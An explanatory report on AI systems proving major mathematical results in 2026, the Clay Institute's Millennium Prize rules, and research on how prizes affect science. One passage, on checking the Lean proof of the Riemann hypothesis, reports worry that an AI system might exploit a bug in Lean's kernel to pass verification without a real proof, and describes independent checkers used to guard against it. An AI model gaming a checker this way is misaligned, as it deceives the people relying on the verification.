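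VP is the class of polynomials of moderate degree that one can compute with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. VNP contains sums of exponentially many such polynomials. The permanent is in VNP, and Valiant proved that it is complete there, in much the same way as SAT is complete for NP. So VP ≠ VNP means that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough for the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that the number must be at least about

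2^(log n)^(4/3) = n^(log n)^(1/3),

again ignoring constants. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The exponent on the right grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it grows very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it reaches 3 only when the table has 134 million rows.

Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls this the most important result in complexity theory so far in 2026. The proof splits into two cases and settles one of them by diagonalization, the technique that relativization had seemed to discredit. Neither company's proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a programme that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began about 25 years earlier and first aimed at this question. The problem was solved without advancing the theory meant for it, as also happened with Deligne's proof of the last Weil conjecture.

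### How near is P versus NP?

Daniel Harlow, a physicist, asked Aaronson whether the proofs made him more confident that P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) answers in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his confidence had dropped from 97% to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis was refuted, and was now back at 96%. His view of how soon a proof would come changed much more. On 25 November, after the result on matrix multiplication, he wrote that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof was not far off.

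Fortnow disagrees and thinks that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine". In a December post, "Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown", he stood by an old prediction that he would not live to see a proof. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to foresee AI models finding his proofs for him, and says he has given up predicting what they will prove next. He makes an exception for P versus NP, which he believes needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

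Fortnow argues that VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply P ≠ NP, or even the closest statement about logical circuits. An algebraic circuit can only add and multiply, while an ordinary program can also manipulate individual bits. Algebraic circuits may therefore be much weaker, and it is easier to prove that a weaker device can't do something. For example, deciding whether a simple logical circuit ever outputs "true" is NP-complete. The similar question of whether an algebraic circuit ever outputs anything but zero is easy to answer by trying random numbers, because a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is very unlikely to give zero.

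Other experts are closer to Fortnow on this. Zhang (2026) relays comments from *New Scientist* in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. Tom Gur of Cambridge said that the proofs go far beyond previous techniques, but that it is unclear how widely they apply. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that P versus NP still needs new methods.

Within two months, AI systems had settled several questions that Aaronson and others had placed near P versus NP in difficulty, so he expects the next one to be settled too. His forecast doesn't depend on VP ≠ VNP implying anything. This reasoning is reasonable, but it assumes that those questions were nearly as hard as P versus NP. His surprise about ω is evidence against that assumption as well as for his forecast. P ≠ NP may be easier to prove than he thought, or bounds on ω may never have been nearly as hard, and people grouped the two together only because they could prove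 neither. Hilbert similarly misjudged the difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems to get the 372 results in the October release. Fortnow remarked at the time that none of the results brought P versus NP any closer. The solved problems are the ones that turned out to be within the model's reach. They are strong evidence of its ability, but weaker evidence about a problem that it has probably tried and failed to solve.

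A more direct measure of the distance to a proof of P ≠ NP, at least for proofs that go through circuits, is how large a logical circuit anybody has proved necessary for some specific problem in NP. The record was about 2n in the 1970s, 3n in 1984 and 3.1n in 2022, where n is the number of input bits. To prove P ≠ NP this way, the bound has to exceed nᵏ for every k. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that the November paper on matrix multiplication also contained the first bound of this kind to grow faster than n. It applies to deciding whether all the items in a list are different, and for a list of n items it grows as n times a power of log n. OpenAI had not noticed the bound, which two outside mathematicians found when they read the proof.

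## The Millennium Prize Problems

P versus NP is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in May 2000. The Boston businessman Landon Clay had set up the institute, a private foundation, in 1998. Its scientific advisers, who included Andrew Wiles, chose the problems, and the institute announced them in Paris, where Hilbert had presented his own list of problems in a lecture in 1900. Only the Riemann hypothesis is on both lists.

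| Problem | What it asks | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | For an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1, do the numbers of solutions modulo each prime reveal how many solutions there are in fractions? | Open |
| Hodge conjecture | Which holes in a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind? | Open |
| Navier–Stokes | Can the smooth flow of an incompressible fluid break down? | Settled in 2026 (it can), no award yet |
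| P versus NP | Can a computer quickly find every answer that it can quickly check? | Open |
| Poincaré conjecture | Is a finite three-dimensional space without edges a sphere if every loop in it shrinks to a point? | Proved in 2002–2003, award refused in 2010 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Do the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on one line? | Proved in 2026, no award yet |
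| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | Do the quantum theories behind the nuclear forces make mathematical sense, and do they rule out particles of arbitrarily small mass? | Open |

An early Clay Mathematics Institute account gave three purposes for the prizes: to recognise mathematical achievements of historic size, to make the public aware that mathematics still has important unsolved problems, and to emphasise the importance of working on the hardest ones. The institute repeated these almost word for word in 2026, but moved recognition from first place to last. It did not list getting the problems solved sooner or measuring the progress of mathematics as purposes. The prizes have the form of inducement prizes, but a recognition prize could also have served most of the institute's purposes.

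### The rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute's current rules, approved by its board in September 2018 and set out in *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), require a solver to publish a complete solution in a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute rather than submit it to the institute. The journal must have a named editorial board, an editor who knows whom to ask for referee reports, a published refereeing process and a place in MathSciNet, the standard index of the mathematical literature. The institute can relax these conditions if experts advise it that a published solution is probably correct.

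Two years must then pass while mathematicians examine the solution, and by the end it must have "general acceptance in the global mathematics community". The institute judges acceptance from the articles, books and conferences that discuss the solution and from any awards for it. It expects to notice any plausible solution, since one would be "effectively unmissable". If it thinks the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, and decides after the committee reports.

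For P versus NP and Navier–Stokes, either a proof or a disproof can earn the prize. For the other five problems, a counterexample earns the full prize only if it effectively resolves the problem. If the problem remains open after a special case is excluded, the author may receive a small award from other funds. Hilbert's list had no such rule, which would have been useful for his problem 21, where the answer depends on the class of equations.

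The Clay Mathematics Institute assigns credit last. It can give the money to one person, divide it among several solvers or their heirs, or give it to nobody. It pays "special attention" to whether a solution depends crucially on ideas published earlier, and it may name the people who published them in the citation or include them in the award. Its decisions are final, it does not explain them, and it normally keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years. A covering page, *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, states that readers should not expect further guidance.

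One strength of the list as a measure of progress is that its problem statements are fixed. An expert wrote an official description of each problem, and a paper on a closely related question does not qualify. The criteria for judging solutions are much vaguer. The rules do not define general acceptance, and they provide only that the institute "may" award a prize when a solution meets every condition, so no solver has a right to the money. This vagueness hardly mattered in 2000, because mathematicians would accept a correct proof once they had read it, and reading it was the only way to find out that it was correct.

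### Perelman and the Poincaré conjecture

On the surface of a ball, any loop can shrink to a point, but on a doughnut a loop around the hole gets stuck. Among finite surfaces without edges, only the sphere lets every loop shrink. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether the same is true of three-dimensional spaces.

The American mathematician Richard Hamilton found a way to attack the question in 1982. He let the shape of a space change over time according to the equation

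∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g),

where g gives the distances in the space and Ric(g) is a measure of its curvature. This Ricci flow works somewhat like heat spreading through metal. Regions that curve like a sphere contract, regions that curve like a saddle expand, and the irregularities tend to even out. The difficulty is that a space shaped like a dumbbell may pinch off at the neck before its two ends become round. Hamilton planned to stop the flow just before that, cut the neck, cap the ends and start again. But he could not rule out certain kinds of pinching that no surgery would repair, or show that the surgeries would not pile up.

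Grigori Perelman, a mathematician in St Petersburg, overcame these obstacles in three preprints, totaling fewer than 70 pages, that he posted online between November 2002 and July 2003. He found a quantity, which he called entropy, that never decreases during the flow, and used it to rule out the worst kinds of pinching. He then showed that only finitely many surgeries occur in any finite time, and that a space in which every loop can be shrunk to a point disappears after a finite time. Only a sphere, or several spheres joined together, which also form a sphere, can disappear in this way. Perelman's argument also proved William Thurston's geometrization conjecture, which describes all finite three-dimensional spaces and includes Poincaré's conjecture as a special case.

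Perelman never sent the preprints to a journal, and he had left out many details. Three teams worked through the preprints and filled gaps but found no serious error. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott began posting notes in 2003, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published an account of over 300 pages in 2006, and John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote a book of about 500 pages, which the Clay Mathematics Institute co-published in 2007. Perelman declined a Fields Medal in August 2006. The institute announced its prize in March 2010 under a clause in its earlier rules that let it accept publication outside a journal.

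Perelman refused the Millennium Prize too. He told the Russian news agency Interfax that his main reason was disagreement with the organised mathematical community, whose decisions he considered unjust, and that Hamilton had contributed no less than he had. His complaint has some merit, since Hamilton had invented Ricci flow and planned the surgery, and the rules at the time already allowed the Clay Institute to include someone for earlier work. The institute had given Hamilton a different award in 2003. After Perelman's refusal, it used the million dollars to fund a post for young mathematicians in Paris.

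This is still the only Millennium Prize the institute has awarded, and it is no evidence that the money prompted any work. Perelman had been studying Ricci flow since the 1990s, before the prize existed, and he did not want it. As a record of mathematical achievement, the award was accurate but about seven years late. The delay was useful, though, because the three teams had to understand Perelman's proof to check it, and what they wrote let other people learn the method.

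### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If the fluid is incompressible and has velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0,

where f is an outside force, such as stirring. Viscosity smooths the flow. The problem is whether it always does so quickly enough, or whether the speed can become infinite within a finite time.

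The fluid's limited energy does not prevent this. Given any solution without a force, there is another that is λ times smaller and λ times faster, namely λu(λx, λ²t). Its energy is

λ² · λ⁻³ = 1/λ

times as large, because energy depends on the square of the speed and on the volume. A swirl could therefore keep getting smaller and faster while using less and less energy. In two dimensions the factor is λ² · λ⁻² = 1, so this escape is not available, and mathematicians proved long ago that two-dimensional flows stay smooth.

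Charles Fefferman's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them is enough. Statements A and B say that a flow without an outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space or in a pattern that repeats through space. Statements C and D say that a flow can break down in these settings, and they allow a smooth outside force. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of C and D, described in its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The fluid starts at rest, and the force sets up a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin. Its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite.

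Even with a force allowed, the hard part was finding a motion whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth. Any incompressible motion solves the equations for some force f, since one can substitute the motion into the equations and define f as the remainder. But for f to stay smooth as the speed becomes infinite, the enormous terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity must cancel almost perfectly.

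On 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones and a few other prominent questions. Nearly 100 agents soon showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down even without a force. OpenAI then moved its agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents had started, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing and checking a version in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof by far the most important an AI model had found.

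This is good evidence that the Clay list affected what people worked on, though the money had little to do with it. OpenAI used the list to choose its targets, and it said that it did not intend to claim the prize. (Nobody can claim it, since the institute takes no submissions, but OpenAI could make itself ineligible by never publishing in a journal.)

Credit is harder to assign than it was for Poincaré. The rumours were about Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Just before OpenAI's announcement, they released proofs that the Euler equations and two related systems can break down under a smooth force. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, noted that they had built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Buckmaster also had a fourth result, closer to Navier–Stokes,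 but according to Computational Complexity (2026), Buckmaster held it back because Lean had not finished checking it. Buckmaster alleged, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of the pair's approach to a related one. OpenAI denied this and said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. The company could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

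The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) praised OpenAI's result but pointed out that it follows a strategy closely related to one that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the institute's rule on earlier work and, partly as a joke, imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since the institute can't give it to an AI. The rule would let the institute include them in an award, and Perelman's refusal gives it reason to seriously consider doing so.

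In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* of 11 September 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute said cautiously that the problem had "apparently been settled" and described its process for evaluating solutions as "deliberately unhurried".

In October, Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues compared OpenAI's Lean proof with the written one. They found that the two do not correspond, according to the summary of their paper in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The theorem still stands, because Lean accepted a proof of it. But the Lean check does not guarantee the written argument, which is what a journal's referees would read.

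Statement C allows an outside force, so OpenAI's September proof solved the official problem but left open whether every flow without a force stays smooth (statement A), a question many experts would have considered more natural. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster, relying heavily on AI, released a Lean-verified proof that flows can also break down without a force. A fixed statement makes clear what counts as a solution, but here it meant that the Millennium problem counted as solved ten weeks before anyone had answered the simpler question.

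### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 is about the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ⋯,

which mathematicians extend from the values of s where this sum makes sense to every complex number except 1. It has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. This is equivalent to a statement about prime numbers. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is a standard smooth estimate of it, then for all x from 2,657 upwards

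|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π),

where the π on the right is the usual 3.14159. For example, there are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion. The estimate is too high by 3,104, and the hypothesis allows an error of about 92,000.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He released his second Navier–Stokes result the same day. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked to, but produced a smaller result about the zeta function. This time Alpöge chose the general approach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length from the four-page note released with the proof, in which Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

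The proof descends from a method of Sergei Stepanov's for counting solutions in finite number systems, the setting of Weil's conjectures. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes many times over at every solution of an equation. If it vanishes m times at each of N solutions, its degree must be at least mN, and so

N ≤ degree / m.

With a well-chosen polynomial, this bound is sharp enough to prove the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for that equation. But a polynomial vanishes repeatedly at a point only if its derivatives also vanish there, and nobody knew how to differentiate a whole number. Claude suggested imitating repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, which turn automorphic forms with one group of symmetries into automorphic forms with another. The chain needs about √X lifts to handle the primes up to X.

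Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof consists of 175,187 files of Lean code, with about 17 million lines, 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Alpöge drafted a version in ordinary prose with Claude. It ran past 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. The code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in arithmetic progressions, just as they use the zeta function to study all primes.

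Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions to ask about any AI-written proof in Lean: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean itself. By the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities were satisfied on all four. The first question was unusually easy to answer because experts had long before added a statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Volunteers only had to confirm that Alpöge had proved that statement and not a subtly different one.

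The fourth question is a reasonable one. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step. Some users worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem, although Breitner has not seen one try without being told to. The volunteers therefore ran several independently written checkers, including Breitner's own, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Another checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

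Mathematicians accepted the result quickly, though few claimed to follow it. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, put the chance of anything "fishy" at approximately zero. Scott Aaronson expected it to take years to distil the ideas. Thomas Bloom said the 250,000 pages surprised him more than the claim did. Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument, but he expects others to simplify it massively, probably soon. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists the day's results in order of how "digested" they are. The unforced Euler proof is first because people can read it, Navier–Stokes is second because its paper is readable but needs more work, and Riemann is last.

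On the same day, in a post headed "Hurried Announcement", Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a very different draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, a year earlier than planned. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI, and one expert had already been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, people using AI models had reported problems in it. That left the other proof as the only one of the two that mathematicians could trust, although they could not read it as they could Masullo's.

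### What the institute is waiting for

The Clay Mathematics Institute responded on 4 December with its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), which calls Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and raises no doubt about the proof. The institute neither promises nor refuses the prize money. It concedes that it wrote its rules when formal verification was much less developed, but holds that their principles are still valid and "concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It looks forward to the struggle for "a rigorous human understanding" of the hypothesis.

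The rules require general acceptance of a proof but don't mention understanding. The Riemann proof was generally accepted within days. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine had predicted on the first day that, if the code passed its checks, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. The remaining requirements are publication, a two-year wait and an examination by the institute. However, the institute has given understanding as the reason acceptance matters, and it has sole authority to interpret the rules.

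If a computer can settle whether a theorem is true, it is no longer obvious what the prize measures. The mathematicians who verified Perelman's proof came to understand it through the same work. When a proof is checked in Lean, mathematicians can trust it without understanding it.

There is a good case for paying once a proof exists. The institute asked whether the hypothesis is true, and the answer is now more certain than refereeing could have made it. After all, most mathematicians accepted Plemelj's flawed solution of Hilbert's problem 21 for decades. People also disagree about what it takes to understand a proof, including whether three experts must each follow all of it or can each follow a different third. If a sponsor starts requiring that people understand the proof only after somebody has solved the problem, every later prize becomes less credible. John Harrison was furious when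 Parliament added a condition to his longitude reward in 1765, requiring him to explain his chronometer so that other clockmakers could copy it.

But Parliament had a reason for its condition, because a single clock that nobody else could build was not much use to a navy. Similarly, most number theorists already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and thousands of published results assumed it, so they wanted a proof mainly for the new ideas it would need. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao made a similar point about Navier–Stokes. He said that a proof in either direction would not transform weather forecasting, because engineers already know how well their simulations of fluids work. He valued a proof for what people would learn from it, and feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

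These arguments show that understanding is valuable, but not that delaying the prize will produce it. The rules let the institute reward the solver and people whose earlier work the solution depends on, but have no provision for people who explain it afterwards. Kleiner, Lott, Morgan and Tian got no share of the Poincaré prize, and whoever turns 17 million lines of Lean into a readable book would get no share of this one. Alpöge was already planning a proper write-up. The institute could encourage understanding more directly by offering a second prize for the best exposition.

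Credit is a better reason to wait. The institute has to consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier ideas, and nobody can yet say which of the proof's 819,000 theorems and lemmas are essential. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio observed that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. It may contain a short argument that rests almost entirely on the work of two or three people. It would be unfortunate to award the money and then discover in 2029 a contributor as important as Hamilton. The institute can't assess this without some understanding of the proof, even if it doesn't value understanding for its own sake, and waiting two years would do little harm.

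To measure progress, it makes sense to record two dates for each problem: when someone proved it and when other people could explain the proof. For the Poincaré conjecture, these were about 2003 and 2006. For the Riemann hypothesis, the first is 2026, and the second may be next year or decades away. The gap between the dates shows roughly how far the ability to find proofs exceeds the ability to learn from them.

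The first date is better evidence about AI than about number theory. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who regards the Riemann hypothesis as the result that people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a resolution in the 2040s, and just before it happened they expected one around 2035. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked in *After Math* whether AI was about to leave mathematics "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. Anyone who thinks so would need to say in which sense, because winning is all a chess player is trying to do, while a proof that nobody can explain achieves only part of a number theorist's aim.

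### A problem without a prize

On the same day as the institute's December statement, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. This conjecture is different from the one Perelman proved, and the institute never offered a prize for it.

Topologists can match spaces continuously or smoothly. A continuous matching may bend and stretch a space but not tear it, so the surface of a cube matches a sphere. A smooth matching also must not create corners or creases. An exotic sphere is itself smooth, but it matches an ordinary sphere only continuously, not smoothly. John Milnor found the first exotic spheres in 1956, in seven dimensions. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) summarises who settled the continuous versions of Poincaré's question: Stephen Smale for five or more dimensions in 1961, Michael Freedman for four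 in 1982, and Perelman for three. Whether exotic spheres exist in four dimensions remained open. 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) describes the problem as equal in difficulty to the Riemann hypothesis.

OpenAI's model showed that such spheres exist in six papers dated 4 December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean has checked the proof that one exists. The papers go on to construct infinitely many. They give two separate arguments. The one with a Lean proof uses monopoles, a tool that topologists borrowed from physics. The other uses "lasagna modules", algebraic objects built by filling a four-dimensional space with surfaces.

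Kim Morrison, a former research mathematician who now writes about Lean, invented lasagna modules with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, posted the day after the papers, Morrison (2026) was delighted that the second argument follows a programme they had helped develop, but sad that it had no Lean proof, "so maybe it is nonsense". Morrison added that this seems to be how mathematics works in late 2026. Morrison also included a plan for formalizing the argument and invited mathematicians to correct the plan and point their AIs at the gaps.

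If this problem had been on the institute's list, the institute would now require journal publication and a two-year wait before considering the disproof for a prize, and it might have to rule on how much the disproof owes to Morrison, Walker and Wedrich. Without a prize, nobody has to decide when the problem officially counts as solved. OpenAI worked on the problem without the prospect of a million dollars, and Morrison started on the explanation within a day. This is only one case, and Morrison had a personal stake in the method, but it suggests that mathematicians will try to understand the solution to a famous problem with or without a prize and its waiting period.

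## Studies of what prizes do to research

Perelman refused his million dollars, and OpenAI did not want the money for Navier–Stokes, but two cases can't show how prizes usually affect research. Economists and sociologists have tried to find out by comparing large numbers of prizewinning people, topics and machines with similar ones that won nothing. Fair comparisons are hard to find because committees don't award prizes at random.

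### Topics after a recognition prize

A recognition prize might attract researchers to a subject by advertising it, or put them off by suggesting that the best work is already done. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, tested this with 405 prizes awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They counted a topic as prizewinning if a winner had published at least ten papers on it, which gave them 11,539 topics. They matched each one with five other topics in the same discipline whose papers, citations and numbers of researchers had grown similarly over the ten years before the prize.

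The prizewinning topics and their matches diverged the year after the prize. Ten years later, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers than their matches and getting 33% more citations. They had 37% more newcomers, nearly half of them at the start of their careers, and 47% more of the discipline's most cited scientists. More funding does not seem to explain the difference. The researchers could check US National Institutes of Health grants for 2,853 of the topics, and those grants stayed flat after the prize.

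The pattern is less reliable than the averages make it look. Only 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew their own matches, when chance alone would give about half. Jin and colleagues also say that they found a statistical link, not a cause. A good committee notices that a subject is about to grow quickly before this shows in the number of papers, and matching topics on their past growth can't correct for that. If a prize draws able newcomers from another topic, that topic's loss should be counted too, but the study does not measure it.

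Prize money made little difference. Topics whose prize came with money had a citation lead only 1.9% larger than that of topics whose prize did not. The lead was 5.3% larger for prizes confined to one discipline, and 14.6% larger when the honoured work was more recent by one standard deviation. For drawing attention to a young subject, what a prize is for therefore probably matters more than how much it pays.

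### Fields medalists after the medal

When John Charles Fields proposed his medal in 1932, he hoped it would encourage the winners to achieve more and stimulate "renewed effort on the part of others". Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, tested whether it encourages the winners. The medal suits such a study because luck plays a large part in who gets it. It is awarded only every four years, to mathematicians no older than about 40. Oded Schramm, a strong candidate for 2002, missed the age limit by about three weeks. Robert Langlands never received the medal, although at least two later medalists built on his programme.

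Borjas and Doran compared 47 Fields medalists with 43 contenders, who had won other major mathematics prizes and had highly cited early work. Before age 40, both groups published about 3.4 papers a year. After the medal, the winners' output fell by about 24% relative to the contenders'. Their papers also received fewer citations on average, and they took on slightly fewer students.

Part of the reason is that the medalists changed subject. Before the medal, about 5% of each group's papers were in fields far from the ones that had made their authors' names. Afterwards this rose to 10% for the contenders and 25% for the medalists. A paper in an unfamiliar field took about 0.2 years longer to prepare. At four papers a year, with the medal making such a move about 15 percentage points more likely, the time lost each year is

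0.15 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.12 years.

That is 12% of a working year, or half of the 24% fall. The paper describes this calculation as rough, and its other estimates of the share range from about two-fifths to four-fifths. The rest of the fall may be due to leisure or to the many invitations that come with a medal.

The results were similar when Borjas and Doran left out everyone who had won the Abel or Wolf Prize. Some contenders had qualified by winning one of these prizes, which mathematicians tend to receive late in their careers, so including them may have given the group too many people who stayed productive. A more serious limitation is that the study covers only people who won the medal or came close. It can't test whether the hope of a medal makes young mathematicians in general work harder, which was the second thing Fields wanted. If thousands of them do work harder, the medal could be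 good for mathematics even though it slows its winners down.

The winners' lower output may not have been a loss. David Mumford, who won his medal for pure mathematics, later worked on the mathematics of vision, and Stephen Smale later made important contributions to theoretical economics. *Analysis of Collaboration in CS Prizewinning with a Nobel-Turing Comparison* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that Nobel laureates also change their research more than their peers do after winning. Economists may respond differently. Borjas and Doran cite a study in which winners of the John Bates Clark Medal published more afterwards.

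Recent studies are fairly favorable about whom prize committees choose. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024) compared winners with equally outstanding researchers who had not won, and found that the winners more often combined existing research in new ways. It found no support for the "Matthew effect", in which people who are already well recognized receive more recognition. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) found that Nobel Prizes tend to go to work that lays new foundations, while other major awards in biology more often go to work that extends existing foundations. A count of awards therefore mixes different kinds of progress, even when every winner deserved to win.

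### Medals and cash at the agricultural shows

Inducement prizes are harder to study because few sponsors have offered enough of them under consistent rules. The Royal Agricultural Society of England is the best exception. Between 1839 and 1939, inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements in its competitions, and the society made 1,986 awards. It offered both cash and medals, so Brunt and colleagues could compare the two.

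Doubling the prize money in a category increased entries by about 7%, and each additional medal increased them by about 12%. When the society offered twice as many cash prizes of the same average value, entries rose by 23%, but larger prizes reduced them slightly. The inventors seem to have wanted the society's approval, which they could advertise. The money would not have repaid them, since a typical prize was about a third of the selling price of a single machine.

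More entries need not mean more invention, so Brunt and colleagues also counted patents. They found no clear effect over the whole century. From 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its categories on a fixed schedule, each extra medal was associated with about 8% more patents in its category, and with 18% more patents that their owners later paid £50 to renew. Doubling the cash added less than 1%. The estimates for medals in general become smaller and statistically uncertain when the analysis adjusts for the cash on offer. Gold medals had the largest estimated effect, but the society announced only 16 of them in the years studied. The evidence that medals worked better than money is therefore suggestive, and weaker than the evidence that prizes attracted entrants.

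Inventors could also have dropped other work to compete for the prizes, or delayed a patent until its category came up for a prize. Brunt and colleagues concluded in their 2011 working paper that redirected effort could not explain the increase in invention, but in the published version of 2012 they wrote that it explained only part of the increase.

### Khan's doubts about historical prizes

The economic historian Zorina Khan is far more sceptical. In *Inventing Prizes*, Khan (2015) re-examined the cases that advocates of prizes like to cite and found that several did not happen as told. Louis Daguerre had no French patent to sell in 1839, though economists often say that the French government bought his photography patent and made it free to all. He told the legislature that his process could not be patented, secured a pension for it with the help of an influential politician, and then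 took out a patent in England. A New York billiards company offered $10,000 in 1863 for a substitute for ivory but never paid it. John Wesley Hyatt, whose celluloid is supposed to be the prize's great success, made much more from his patents and companies. Advocates also rarely mention that Spain, Venice and Holland had all offered large sums for a solution to the longitude problem and given up before the well-known longitude reward.

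The big prize-giving societies did not do much better. By 1820 a French society for the encouragement of industry had paid out only 41.6% of the prize money it had offered. Sometimes nobody entered, and sometimes the problem had already been solved elsewhere. London's Royal Society of Arts refused for decades to reward patented inventions, so inventors with valuable machines took out patents and ignored the society. *Prestige and Profit* confirms this pattern with data on several thousand of the society's prizes. For example, Samuel Clegg patented an important gas meter in 1815, and the society gave its gold medal to someone who made a small improvement to it.

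Khan also studied who won prizes. Among Britain's great inventors, an elite education doubled the chance of winning one, while scientific or technical training made no significant difference. In a sample of some 20,000 entries at American industrial fairs, richer exhibitors were more likely to win gold and silver medals, but most of the variation in awards remained unexplained. Khan concludes that the history of innovation prizes is "a cautionary tale rather than … a success story".

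Differences between the prizes probably help explain why this finding seems to contradict the agricultural study. The Royal Agricultural Society accepted patented machines, so it did not drive the best inventors away. It also tested entries on working farms, where its engineers measured the force needed to pull each plough. Judges at the American fairs said they were rewarding ingenuity, but they also rewarded neatness, cheapness and triumph over personal adversity. Khan's evidence is strongest against prizes that give judges this much discretion.

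### When a prize beats a patent or a grant

A patent lets the inventor charge high prices for some years. People who can't afford the invention go without, but no official has to decide what it is worth. A prize is a single payment, after which everyone can use the invention freely. The sponsor has to set the amount beforehand and later decide who has won. A grant pays for the work whether or not it succeeds.

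Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, set out the standard way to compare prizes with patents, which is to ask what the sponsor knows and what only the inventors know. In Khan's summary, patents tend to do better when the sponsor can't judge an invention's value or cost, because they leave those judgments to the market. Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, usefully distinguish knowing what one needs from knowing how to make it. Prizes suit a sponsor who knows the need but not the technology. If the sponsor knows neither, patents are usually better, provided that inventors can bear the risk of failure. The greater that risk, the stronger the case for the sponsor to share it by paying costs in advance or promising a reward.

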